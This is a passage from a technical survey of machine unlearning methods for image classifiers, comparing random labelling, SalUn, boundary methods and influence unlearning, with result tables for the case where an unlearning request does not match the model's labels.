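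Random labelling has more than one version. In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues trained on the whole training set, with random labels only on the forget pictures. Later papers usually describe training on the forget data alone. Fan and colleagues describe it that way too, but their random-labelling run probably used the retained data as well. Its ten epochs took 2.45 minutes, close to the 2.28 minutes for ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retained data. Ten epochs of Boundary Expand, which trains on the forget data alone, took only 0.25 minutes. Using the retained data would also explain why retain accuracy stayed at 99.92%.

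In the random-forgetting experiment, most of the damage did not show up in accuracy. Forget accuracy was 92.39%, only about two points below the reference, but the membership score was 37.36%, compared with 12.88% for the reference. The model still classified most of the forget pictures correctly, but with unusually low confidence, which an attacker could use to work out which pictures someone had asked to remove.

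### SalUn

Fan and colleagues thought that random labelling changed too many weights. They restrict the training to weights that matter for the forget data, and they find these with one gradient calculation:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the forget data, with the true labels, at the original weights.
2. Give each weight a mask value m of 1 if the size of its gradient is at least a threshold γ, and 0 otherwise. With γ at the median, half the weights get a 1.
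3. Give each forget picture a random wrong label.
4. Train as usual, but multiply every update by m, so that the other half of the weights never move.

The training minimises

(average loss on the forget data, random labels) + α · (average loss on the retained data, true labels)

A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would change the loss on the forget data a lot. The weight may also be important for the retained data, but the gradient calculation doesn't use that data, so the second term of the objective has to account for it.

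Freezing more weights reduces forgetting, so someone has to choose a share that avoids both too little forgetting and too much. Fan and colleagues tried shares between 10% and 90%, and larger forget sets did better with more weights frozen.

SalUn had the lowest Gap of the methods Fan and colleagues tested for the random tenth. For the single class, it tied with L1-sparse unlearning at 0.56. When the request grew to a random half of the training set, SalUn still had the lowest Gap, but it rose to 2.65, mostly because retain accuracy fell to 94.28% while the reference stayed at 100%. If plain random labelling did use the retained data in these runs, it differs from SalUn mainly in the mask and in the range of learning rates they searched.

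In 2025, *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* compared methods that have no access to the retained data, so it ran SalUn without its second term, which uses that data. With a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, retain accuracy fell to 73.37%, and the model still recognised 11.24% of the forgotten class. With ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, retain accuracy stayed at 98.80%. The term was therefore essential in the first setting but seems to have mattered little in the second. In their own comparison, Zhu and colleagues print SalUn's second term with the forget data in place of the retained data. This is probably a misprint, because the objective would then train each forget picture towards both its true label and a wrong one.

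### Boundary Shrink

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) plotted the features of a retrained model and saw that the pictures of the removed class had scattered among the other classes, mostly near the edges of those classes. Boundary Shrink tries to reproduce this by giving each forget picture the label of the class just across the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs for which two labels tie for the highest score.

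To find that label, it borrows a trick from research on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Training asks how the loss changes with each weight. The trick asks how the loss changes with each pixel:

1. Calculate ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the forget picture x, using the true label y and the original model f.
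2. Change every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(f(x), y)).
3. Ask the original model to label x'. Its answer is the "nearest wrong label", y_near.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the unaltered pictures x, each with its label y_near.

The sign function keeps the gradient's direction and discards its size, so x' is the result of one step of fixed length. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the step size Fan and colleagues used. If shifting each pixel of a truck picture by 0.1 makes the model classify it as an automobile, the method then trains the model to classify the original picture as an automobile.

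Chen and colleagues choose a fairly large ε so that a single step is enough, since the change doesn't have to go unnoticed as it would in an attack. "Nearest" is therefore only approximate, because one long step may land in a class beyond the closest one. The step may also fail to leave the original class. Then y_near equals y, and step 4 would train the model on the label it should forget. Chen and colleagues give no rule for this case.

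The results below are from their experiment on CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, a small image network. Test accuracy is for the nine remaining classes.

| | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 100.00 | 85.74 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.22 | 100.00 | 86.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.84 | 97.16 | 80.42 |
| Random labelling | 10.40 | 98.49 | 81.81 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.94 | 99.24 | 83.13 |
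| Boundary Expand | 8.96 | 98.03 | 81.07 |

Boundary Shrink beat random labelling on all three measures, which supports the idea that the choice of wrong label matters. Chen and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that random labels move the boundaries of the remaining classes in random directions and leave the model conspicuously uncertain about the forget pictures. On these accuracies, plain fine-tuning was closer to the reference than either boundary method, but it took much longer, and a membership attack still identified most of the forget data as training data. Boundary Shrink ran 4.8 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 times as fast on a set of celebrity faces.

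Other researchers got worse results with boundary shifting. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the model still recognised about a fifth of the removed class. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* reports that a Swin Transformer reached only 58.18% test accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 82.77% for the reference. *Position* notes that researchers have mostly tested boundary methods on whole classes or clusters. For single examples, it found no clear relation between a picture's distance from the boundary and how hard it was to unlearn.

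AMUN, a 2025 method for random forgetting by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, changes the last step of Boundary Shrink by training on the altered picture with the wrong label instead of the original picture with that label. The model already gives the altered picture that label, so training disturbs the boundary only nearby, and test accuracy holds up. After AMUN removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, even strong membership attacks did no better than guessing.

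### Boundary Expand

The search for wrong labels takes time, so Chen and colleagues also proposed a version without it. They add one output to the last layer for a temporary, empty class, fine-tune the model on the forget data with this class as the label, and then delete the added output. Each forget picture now gets whichever of the original labels has the highest score.

The softmax formula shows why this can work. While the model learns to put trucks in the extra class, training lowers every other label's score in proportion to that label's current probability. At first "truck" has nearly all the probability, so training mostly lowers its score and barely changes those of "automobile" and "ship". The scores stop falling once the extra class has most of the probability, which gives the method a natural end. If the score for "truck" is still above those of the other original labels at that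 point, the model will classify the picture as a truck again when the extra output is removed. That would account for at least some of the 8.96% of forget pictures that the model of Chen and colleagues still classified correctly.

Boundary Expand ran 29.7 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10. Its drawback is that nothing in the training determines which label comes second.

### When the label also covers classes that must stay

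The "nearest wrong label" is clear when the class to be removed has its own label, as trucks do. When the request is to remove "boy" and "girl" from a superclass model, the label y for a picture of a boy is "people". Step 2 of Boundary Shrink raises the loss for "people", and if the picture crosses a boundary, it lands in another superclass, perhaps one of the mammal groups. The model has no boundary between boys and men because it has no separate outputs for them. Boundary Shrink can therefore only use the outer boundary of "people", which fine-tuning moves inwards past the pictures of boys.

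For nearly nine in ten pictures of boys and girls, Boundary Shrink trains the model away from the label that the retrained reference gives and towards a wrong one. The remaining pictures do need another label, but identifying them requires retraining. When Zhu and colleagues ran Boundary Shrink on this request, forget accuracy fell to 18.11%.

Boundary Expand, random labelling and some later refinements have the same difficulty, since they treat the current label as the one to remove. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary and lets the user steer pictures towards a chosen wrong label. It requires the model to misclassify the forget data, and acknowledges that this differs from the usual goal of matching a retrained model. For class removal, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny estimates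 the reference's probabilities by sharing the removed label's probability among the remaining labels, with more going to similar classes, and trains the model towards that estimate. This comes closer to matching a retrained model, but it still assumes that the removed label should end up with no probability, which is wrong for "people".

### Influence unlearning

Influence unlearning tries to calculate where retraining would have ended. Write L_r for the sum of the losses over the retained data and L_f for the sum over the forget data. The original training minimised L_r + L_f. If it reached a minimum, at weights θ\*, the gradient there is zero:

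∇L_r(θ\*) + ∇L_f(θ\*) = 0

Retraining would look for weights θ\* + Δ at which the gradient of L_r alone is zero. If Δ is small, the gradient changes almost in a straight line:

∇L_r(θ\* + Δ) ≈ ∇L_r(θ\*) + H · Δ

H is the Hessian of L_r, a table of second derivatives that records how the slope in each weight changes when any weight moves. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives Δ = −H⁻¹ · ∇L_r(θ\*). By the first equation, −∇L_r(θ\*) equals ∇L_f(θ\*), so

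Δ = H⁻¹ · ∇L_f(θ\*)

For example, a model with one weight θ might fit the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimising the sum of the losses ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The best θ is the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss for 9 at θ = 5 is 5 − 9 = −4. Each of the other two numbers contributes a curvature of 1, so H is 2. To remove the 9, the formula gives Δ = −4 / 2 = −2 and a new weight of 3, which is exactly the mean of 2 and 4.

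Like gradient ascent, an influence estimate moves the weights along the gradient of the forget loss. The inverse Hessian scales the move, so the weights move a little where the retained loss curves steeply and a lot where it is flat. The method takes only one step, so there is no stopping point to choose.

The formula comes from statistics, where influence functions describe how an estimate changes when one data point changes. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang used them to explain neural networks' predictions in 2017, and Zachary Izzo and colleagues used them to delete data in 2021. The usual version replaces H with the Hessian of the whole training set, which an engineer could calculate once and reuse for every later request. In the example above, that Hessian is 3, so the new weight is 3.67 instead of 3. The error is large because the request removed a third of the data. It would be negligible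 if the request removed one example in a thousand.

Golatkar and colleagues proved in 2019 that the step using the retained data's Hessian is exact if the loss is quadratic (its curvature is the same everywhere) and training has converged. They also derived a longer formula for training that stops before converging.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the original weights are at a minimum, the loss is close to quadratic between the old and new weights, and the removal is small. Deep networks generally don't meet the first assumption because engineers stop training after a set number of epochs, when the gradient is small but not zero. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can turn even a small gradient into a large change to the weights in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has many such directions because it has about 11 million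 weights and only 50,000 training images.

The second assumption also fails, because the curvature of a deep network's loss varies from place to place and may be zero or negative in some directions. If it is zero in any direction, the inverse does not exist. Negative curvature makes the formula step towards a maximum of the retained loss in that direction instead of a minimum.

Whether the removal is small depends on the request. Removing a class from CIFAR-10 removes 10% of the data and takes the model's confidence on those pictures from nearly one to nearly zero, which is a large change to extrapolate from the curvature at a single point. Boys and girls make up only 2% of CIFAR-100, and if the model predicts superclasses, the reference's predictions for most of them are close to the original model's. The assumption that the removal is small, at least, therefore holds better under model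 mismatch.

The Hessian is also far too large to calculate. For 11 million weights it would have more than 100 trillion entries. Fan and colleagues use an approximation called WoodFisher, which Sidak Pal Singh and Dan Alistarh developed in 2020 for pruning networks. It needs only ordinary gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss on one training example, written as a column of numbers, WoodFisher replaces the Hessian with

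λ · I + (average of g · gᵀ over a sample of training examples)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. An algebraic shortcut, the Woodbury identity, lets the computer build the inverse one gradient at a time. The average can never have negative curvature, and λ keeps the inverse from blowing up in flat directions, so the approximation removes both of the problems with inverting H.

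However, it does so partly by assumption. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has tiny gradients, so λ can outweigh the average. The inverse is then roughly 1/λ in every direction, and influence unlearning reduces to one step of gradient ascent whose length the engineer chose. This may be why the method is so sensitive to its settings. Fan and colleagues tried values between 1 and 20 for a WoodFisher setting and found that forget accuracy varied widely, even for a single request.

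Results for influence estimates also vary between groups. Fan and colleagues report a retain accuracy of 94.78% after removing a CIFAR-10 class. Zhu and colleagues report 88.15% for the same task, and 37.61% after removing "boy" and "girl" from a CIFAR-100 model that had separate labels for them. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* reports that the method was steadier than Boundary Shrink across networks. With the Swin Transformer, it removed the class almost entirely and kept a test accuracy of 72.99% on the other classes. *Position* describes the method as impractical for removing single examples, because each removal needs two computationally intensive calculations with the Hessian.

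In principle, influence unlearning suits model mismatch better than relabelling does. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues exempt it from their criticism of ascent because it is not designed to make the model worse on the forget data. The formula estimates what a "people" classifier would have become without the boys and girls. If that classifier would still call most of them people, an accurate calculation would leave those predictions unchanged. The calculation used in practice is not accurate enough. When Zhu and colleagues tried it, forget accuracy dropped to 34.67%, against 88.22% for the reference. The gradient of the forget loss points towards a lower score for "people", and only the Hessian captures how the babies, men and women keep that score from falling. If the approximation loses that information, the update lowers the score too much.

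## What is model mismatch, and what should the model forget under it?

A person who asks a company to remove "boy" and "girl" from a model usually doesn't know which labels the model uses. The model's engineers chose those labels for their own purposes, and the labels may be much coarser than the request. Zhu and colleagues worked out the ways a request and a model can be mismatched. They released the work as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

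### Three levels and four cases

Zhu and colleagues compare the level of detail of the forget data (L_D), the model's output (L_M) and the target concept (L_T). The sign ≺ means "finer than", so L_T ≺ L_M when the target concept is "boy" and the model predicts only "people". They build four cases from the classes and superclasses of CIFAR-100. In all four, the forget data are the training pictures of boys and girls. The last column gives the retrained reference's accuracy, in percent, on everything the requester wants removed.

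| | Relation | Model's labels | Target concept | Reference's forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | L_D = L_T = L_M | 100 classes | "boy" and "girl" | 0.00 |
| Model mismatch | L_D = L_T ≺ L_M | 20 superclasses | "boy" and "girl" | 88.22 |
| Target mismatch | L_D = L_M ≺ L_T | 100 classes | "people" | 0.00 |
| Data mismatch | L_D ≺ L_T = L_M | 20 superclasses | "people" | 0.00 |

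The all-matched case is ordinary class-wise forgetting. Under model mismatch, the forget data cover exactly what the requester wants removed, but the model has no label that fits it. Under target mismatch and data mismatch, the forget data are incomplete. For example, the requester wants all people removed but has marked only the boys and girls. Under data mismatch, the model has a single label for people, which can be used to find the missing pictures. Under target mismatch, the model has separate labels for babies, men and women, and nothing in the labels connects those classes with the request.

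When the target is "people", the pictures of babies, men and women are neither forget data, because nobody marked them, nor retained data, because the reference model is trained without them. Somebody has to find them, and for target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues assume that the engineer at least knows how many more classes belong to the target concept.

They built the same four cases from CIFAR-10. Because it has no official superclasses, they paired its ten classes by their own judgment of similarity: airplane and bird, automobile and truck, cat and dog, deer and frog, horse and ship. The forget data are the automobiles, and the wider concept, which they call "vehicle", is automobiles and trucks. In ordinary speech airplanes and ships are vehicles too, so this set-up is more artificial than the one with people.

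Researchers studied model mismatch before it had this name. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) and *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the superclasses of CIFAR-100 and then removed single classes, such as rockets. Both papers call this subclass unlearning and refer to CIFAR-100 with its superclass labels as CIFAR-20.

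### The combinations left out

Each of the three places can have either of two levels, which gives eight combinations, and Zhu and colleagues study four of them. One of the other four has superclasses in all three places, so it is another all-matched case.

Zhu and colleagues reject two more cases as impractical because the forget data would cover more than the target concept. For example, a requester might hand over every picture of a person but want only the boys and girls removed. They argue that in practice a user or an examiner finds too few of the relevant pictures, not too many. Rejecting these cases is mostly reasonable, since an engineer could sort out the surplus before unlearning starts. But an automatic filter could flag every person when the request concerned only children, and sorting those pictures would require the finer labels that the filter lacked.

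In the remaining combination, the requester wants "people" removed and hands over all the pictures of people, while the model has 100 labels. Zhu and colleagues treat this as similar to the all-matched case. They are right about the goal, because five labels disappear and the reference scores zero on all of them, but it is less certain that the methods behave the same way. In *NOVO*, Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested selective synaptic dampening, Foster and colleagues' method, which shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget data than for the rest. They used a Vision Transformer, a larger type of image network, on CIFAR-100. Forget accuracy averaged 7.4% after removing one class, 32.2% after removing ten and 90.4% after removing forty.

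Zhu and colleagues also consider a third level, a subset of one class, such as some of the pictures of boys. This raises the number of combinations to 27, of which they count six as new. In one of the six, the model predicts superclasses, and the requester wants both boys and girls removed but supplies only one of the two classes. The model's labels are too coarse and the forget data are incomplete, and real requests could easily have both problems. The reference's forget accuracy is still 88.22%, because the reference depends on the target concept regardless of how much of it the requester found.

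The scheme assumes that concepts nest inside one another. A request to remove everyone wearing a hat does not fit in the table, because that group could include babies, boys, girls, men and women. A typical privacy request, to remove the photographs of one person, fits only at the third level.

### Why the reference still recognises boys and girls

The reference model was not trained on the removed pictures of boys and girls, but it still classifies them with 88.22% accuracy. It assigns each picture one of 20 labels, and a girl looks much more like the women in its training data than like a tractor or a crocodile. Its accuracy on new pictures in general is lower, at 78.50%.

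The reference for the all-matched case is trained on the same pictures, but with 100 labels instead of 20. It misclassifies every boy and girl, just as a model retrained without trucks misclassifies every truck. The 20-label and 100-label references therefore differ by 88 points in forget accuracy, although both were trained without the same data.

The result doesn't depend much on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested two other image networks and found 87.44% with VGG-19 and 88.11% with WideResNet. The result also holds for CIFAR-10, where a model retrained without automobiles assigns 87.76% of automobile images to the right superclass, which it learned from trucks.

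He and colleagues call a forget accuracy well below the reference's "over-forgetting", and zero would be an extreme case here. They attribute it to methods that give the forget data wrong labels. Such a method might train the model to label a picture of a certain boy as a fish, while the retained data still train it to label men as people. He and colleagues argue that this conflict makes the model memorise the boy's picture even more firmly than before, so that it learns a false label for the picture instead of forgetting what it had learned.

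Over-forgetting can reveal the unlearning request. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Foster and colleagues repeat an example from Vikram Chundawat and colleagues, in which a model recognises other aircraft but labels a Boeing as a mushroom.

### How much the siblings teach

The boy and girl classes look very much like other classes in their superclass, but many classes don't have such close matches. Foster and colleagues removed five classes from CIFAR-20 models, one at a time, and retrained a reference model for each. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the removed class. The original model was trained on all the data.

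| Removed class | Siblings that still teach the label | Original, ResNet-18 | Reference, ResNet-18 | Reference, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | cloud, forest, mountain, plain | 96.27 | 91.47 | 95.12 |
| Baby | boy, girl, man, woman | 86.98 | 80.03 | 93.23 |
| Lamp | clock, keyboard, telephone, television | 72.66 | 22.95 | 34.55 |
| Rocket | lawn-mower, streetcar, tank, tractor | 79.34 | 10.74 | 22.26 |
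| Mushroom | apple, orange, pear, sweet pepper | 72.22 | 10.48 | 26.57 |

Training ResNet-18 on pictures of the sea raised its accuracy on the sea by only about five points, because it had already learned nearly everything it needed from pictures of clouds, plains and mountains. Training it on pictures of rockets raised its accuracy on rockets by almost 69 points, because pictures of lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors give little basis for putting a rocket in the same group.

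He and colleagues found the same contrast, though with lower values. Their ResNet-18 references recognised 3.04% of the removed training pictures showing rockets and 80.08% of those showing the sea, compared with 1.60% and 83.60% for test pictures. The training and test results are similar because both sets of pictures are equally new to a model that never trained on the class.

So the right forget accuracy under model mismatch can be anywhere from almost zero to more than 90%, and it can't be determined from the label scheme alone. This limits what the experiments of Zhu and colleagues can establish. Boys, girls and automobiles all have close sibling classes, so in both of their model-mismatch requests a method scores well by leaving forget accuracy high. If the request were to remove rockets, a method would need low forget accuracy to score well.

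### Making the model fail instead

Some researchers want the model to fail on the removed subclass, whatever a retrained model would do. Roy and colleagues designed NOVO for this, a Vision Transformer with a learned key for each class or subclass. During training, they repeatedly withhold a random set of keys and teach the network to be unable to predict the corresponding classes. The operator can later make the model forget a class by withdrawing its key, without further training.

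They tested it on the same five CIFAR-20 subclasses as Foster and colleagues, and took their comparison figures from that earlier work. The table shows percentages on test images, averaged over the five removals. ASSD is a version of selective synaptic dampening that needs no manual tuning. The last column, which is not in their table, is the distance from the reference's forget accuracy.

| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Distance from reference |
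|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7 | 95.4 | 41.1 |
| Retrained reference | 94.6 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 95.5 | 43.5 | 10.8 |
| ASSD | 94.3 | 27.0 | 27.3 |
| NOVO | 96.7 | 14.4 | 39.9 |

Roy and colleagues count a lower forget accuracy as better, so NOVO comes first and the retrained reference comes last among the models that have forgotten anything. Foster and colleagues wanted to match the reference, and by that standard the order of the three methods is reversed, with NOVO almost as far below the reference as the original model is above it. Both rankings are correct because they apply different standards to the same numbers.

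The comparison is rough. The reference is an ordinary Vision Transformer, and a NOVO network retrained without the subclass might score differently. The 54.3% is also an average of scores that range from 22% for rockets to 95% for the sea in the previous table, so a method could match the average and be wrong about every class.

Roy and colleagues explain that NOVO still recognised 14.4% of the removed pictures because similar subclasses remain in the superclass. The same mechanism keeps the reference at 88.22% on boys and girls, but here it counts as a shortfall.

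Other papers share this goal. Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, aim for the lowest possible accuracy on a subclass even though their model predicts only superclasses. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) counts it as a success when a search for "monkey" no longer finds marmosets. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) counts an accuracy of 0.00% on "aquarium fish" as complete unlearning. Zero would match the reference if the model had a separate label for aquarium fish. If its only label for them were "fish", zero would probably be over-forgetting, since the model would still have learned that label from flatfish, rays, sharks and trout.

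### Removing data or removing an ability

Suppose that parents withdraw consent for a company to train on photographs of their children. They want the influence of those photographs removed, and retraining the model without the photographs does that fully. The retrained model may still recognise children as people, because it could have learned to do so from other pictures. The same reasoning applies to copyright claims and to pictures that a company had no right to collect. In all these cases, the right goal is to match the retrained model. Making the model fail to recognise children would add a fault that nobody requested, which would be dangerous in a car that has to detect pedestrians.

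Other requests concern what the model can do. The operator of a public wildlife camera might not want the model to reveal where a rare monkey lives. Deleting the training pictures of that monkey could achieve very little, because the model could learn most of what it needs from pictures of other monkeys. Even exact retraining would fail to meet the request, so unlearning should be judged by low forget accuracy rather than by closeness to the reference. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) goes further and defines the request as a list of classes, such as dog breeds, without specifying any training examples.

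Under model mismatch, removing an ability adds a distinction that the model's predictions did not make before. If a classifier has the single label "people" for men and boys, it must tell them apart to keep calling men people while calling boys something else. Anyone who can query the model could then use its failures to detect children. This makes things worse if the purpose was to stop the model from singling out children.

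The model must also give some other label to the pictures it no longer recognises. When Roy and colleagues removed the whole "people" superclass, NOVO mostly classified people as non-insect invertebrates, a group that includes crabs, snails and worms, because no remaining superclass was close. They acknowledge that consistently strange answers could raise suspicion and reveal what the model was made to forget.

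Deleting the output doesn't work either. When Roy and colleagues tried this for the subclass requests, retain accuracy fell from 96.7% to 76.7%, because the siblings share the same outputs. The siblings should therefore be scored separately. In the "boy" and "girl" request, babies, men and women are only 3 of the 98 retained classes, so a model that stopped recognising people would lose only about three points of retain accuracy. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* deals with this by scoring the four other kinds of fish separately from the 95 unrelated classes.

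## How does the order of methods change when the request does not match the labels?

Zhu and colleagues compared TARF, their own method, with eight existing ones on all four cases. TARF combines gradient ascent with training on the retained data. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 on the ordinary labels and another on the superclasses. They took most of the settings from earlier papers on ordinary class removal. In their released example commands for CIFAR-10, fine-tuning runs for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and gradient ascent runs for five epochs at 0.0001.

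The table shows the Gap on CIFAR-100, averaged over repeated runs. Lower is better.

| | All matched | Model mismatch | Target mismatch | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.49 | 6.34 | 28.87 | 43.25 |
| Random labelling | 1.66 | 20.75 | 27.66 | 32.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.93 | 39.18 | 8.95 | 2.75 |
| Boundary Shrink | 5.20 | 36.27 | 15.03 | 5.86 |
| L1-sparse | 6.24 | 7.84 | 30.52 | 48.64 |
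| SalUn | 8.46 | 19.71 | 27.45 | 39.42 |
| Influence unlearning | 25.75 | 27.08 | 42.03 | 13.54 |
| SCRUB (2024 figures) | 0.64 | 78.14 | 29.60 | 36.83 |

The averages seem to rest on only two runs each, so small differences between methods mean little. Under model mismatch, for instance, the table's Gap of 6.34 for fine-tuning is the mean of 4.58 in one run and 8.11 in another.

SCRUB's row comes from the 2024 preprint. The 2026 conference version reportedly gives SCRUB very different scores, so it is safer to rank the other seven methods first.

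### From all matched to model mismatch

The mismatch hurts gradient ascent most. Its Gap is 2.93, the third lowest of the seven methods, when the model has separate labels for boys and girls, but 39.18, the highest, when the model has only the label "people". L1-sparse unlearning rises from fifth place to second, even though its own Gap gets slightly worse, because most of the other methods get much worse.

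| Rank on CIFAR-100 | All matched | Model mismatch | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Random labelling | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Boundary Shrink | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| L1-sparse | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| SalUn | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Influence unlearning | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orders are:

ρ = 1 − 6 · S / (n · (n² − 1))

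Here n is the number of methods and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Between the all-matched and model-mismatch columns, S is 0 + 4 + 16 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 46, so ρ is about 0.18. A method's rank on ordinary class removal therefore barely predicts its rank under model mismatch, although fine-tuning comes first in both.

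The exact value of ρ could easily change, because SalUn and random labelling are only a point apart under model mismatch and random labelling was ahead in one of the two runs. If they swapped ranks, ρ would be 0.32, which is still low.

### What the methods got wrong

The next table breaks the two cases down. All figures are percentages, and MM stands for model mismatch.

| | Forget accuracy, all matched | Retain accuracy, all matched | Forget accuracy, MM | Retain accuracy, MM | Membership score, MM |
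|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 97.85 | 88.22 | 98.58 | 25.78 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 96.44 | 95.45 | 95.91 | 11.56 |
| L1-sparse | 0.00 | 82.57 | 87.11 | 84.35 | 15.56 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 77.00 | 74.78 | 79.98 | 65.61 |
| Random labelling | 0.56 | 96.00 | 87.11 | 96.27 | 97.95 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.00 | 39.80 | 39.95 | 97.22 | 83.28 |
| Boundary Shrink | 12.83 | 97.17 | 18.56 | 95.87 | 94.95 |
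| Gradient ascent | 1.61 | 95.00 | 8.06 | 94.98 | 97.34 |

Gradient ascent left forget accuracy below 10% and retain accuracy at about 95% in both cases. The reference changed, though, so its forget accuracy of 8.06% under model mismatch was 80 points too low. Its membership score was off by 72 points, and these two errors made up about 97% of the total. Boundary Shrink failed in the same way.

Random labelling's mean forget accuracy is only about one point from the reference's, although neither run was that close, with scores of 80.11% and 94.11%. Nearly all of its Gap comes from the membership score. The model still labels most of the pictures of boys and girls "people", but the membership test classifies almost all of these pictures as ones the model never saw. With the reference, the test does so for only about a quarter of them.

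L1-sparse unlearning has a different weakness. It lost roughly 15 points of retain accuracy on the 100-label model and about as much on the superclass model. This put it behind gradient ascent and Boundary Shrink in the all-matched case, where those two did little visible damage to the retained data. Under model mismatch, its weakness is small compared with theirs.

Influence unlearning's Gap changes least between the two cases, from 25.75 in one to 27.08 in the other, but it reflects different errors in each. In the all-matched case, the method forgot the boys and girls completely but damaged the rest of the model so badly that it classified only 39.80% of the retained pictures correctly. Under model mismatch, it kept retain accuracy at 97.22% but forgot far too much about boys and girls.

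### How good is first place?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that earlier methods do well when everything matches and poorly in the other three cases. Whether fine-tuning does poorly under model mismatch depends on what its Gap of 6.34 is compared with. The conclusion seems harsh at first because that Gap is not large by itself.

If a company ignored the request, its model might still classify every training picture correctly, and the membership test might identify all the boys and girls as training data. Under model mismatch, such a model would differ from the reference by 11.78 points on forget accuracy, 1.42 on retain accuracy and 25.78 on the membership score. If its test accuracy equalled the reference's, its Gap would be about 9.7. Fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning do slightly better than this hypothetical model, and the other five methods in the ranking do worse.

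In the all-matched case, a company that did nothing would have a Gap of about 50, and all seven methods easily beat that. Fine-tuning therefore ranks first in both cases for different reasons. In ordinary class removal, it changes the model's behaviour a great deal and ends up close to the reference. Under model mismatch, the reference is already close to the original model, and fine-tuning forgets too little.

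### The same models against another reference

The comparison between model mismatch and data mismatch is unusually clean because only the reference changes. Under data mismatch, the requester wants all people removed, but the model and the forget data stay the same. None of the eight methods takes information about the target concept, so each one does the same thing in both cases.

Gradient ascent moves from last of the seven methods under model mismatch to first, with a Gap of 2.75. L1-sparse unlearning falls from second to seventh, with a Gap of 48.64. The order is the reverse of the model-mismatch order, except that fine-tuning and L1-sparse unlearning are swapped. S is 110, compared with 112 for an exact reversal, and ρ is −0.96.

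This reversal is weak evidence of the methods' quality, because the two references are far apart. They differ by 88 points in forget accuracy and 74 in membership score, which puts them about 41 points apart on the Gap's scale. A model close to one must be far from the other, so its two Gaps must sum to at least about 41. The sum is 41.93 for gradient ascent, which is about the minimum, and 56.48 for L1-sparse unlearning.

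Gradient ascent also ranked first by luck, in a sense. It was applied only to the boys and girls, but lowering their score for "people" also removed babies, men and women. That counts as success if the requester wanted those three classes removed too.

Because the unlearned models are the same, the two sets of scores together reveal something that neither reveals alone: how well each model still recognised babies, men and women. For gradient ascent, forget accuracy was 6.98% over all five classes of people and 8.06% over boys and girls. The classes are equally large, so accuracy on the other three was

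(5 × 6.98 − 2 × 8.06) / 3 ≈ 6.3%

Under data mismatch, retain accuracy over the 95 classes outside "people" was 97.78%. Averaging in three more classes at 6.3% gives 94.98% over 98 classes, the same retain accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report under model mismatch.

Gradient ascent made the model fail on about 94% of the babies, men and women it was meant to keep, and retain accuracy barely reflected this. The same calculation gives about 14% for Boundary Shrink and 35% for influence unlearning. SalUn kept about 82%, L1-sparse unlearning about 91% and random labelling about 98%. Random labelling therefore did little harm to the sibling classes, though it had many other faults.

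### When the wider concept has no label

Target mismatch differs from the all-matched case in the same way, since the requester wants all people removed but the model and the forget data don't change. Nearly every method does badly because it either leaves babies, men and women untouched or trains on them. After fine-tuning, the model recognised about 97% of them.

Gradient ascent has the lowest Gap on CIFAR-100 here too, at 8.95. The model it produces is about 36% accurate on babies, men and women, even though each of those classes had its own label and none was marked for removal. The same model scored 2.93 in the all-matched case, where this damage hardly showed in the scores.

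Influence unlearning ranks last of the seven methods at 42.03, although it did comparatively well under data mismatch. It damaged the 100-label model, which counts against it regardless of what the requester wanted.

### Does CIFAR-10 give the same order?

The order of methods changes only partly. In the next table, the first four columns are Gaps, and the last two are accuracies under model mismatch, in percent. The reference for model mismatch has a forget accuracy of 87.76% and a retain accuracy of 99.58%.

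| | All matched | Model mismatch | Target mismatch | Data mismatch | Forget accuracy, MM | Retain accuracy, MM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.96 | 5.06 | 26.18 | 48.23 | 94.78 | 98.65 |
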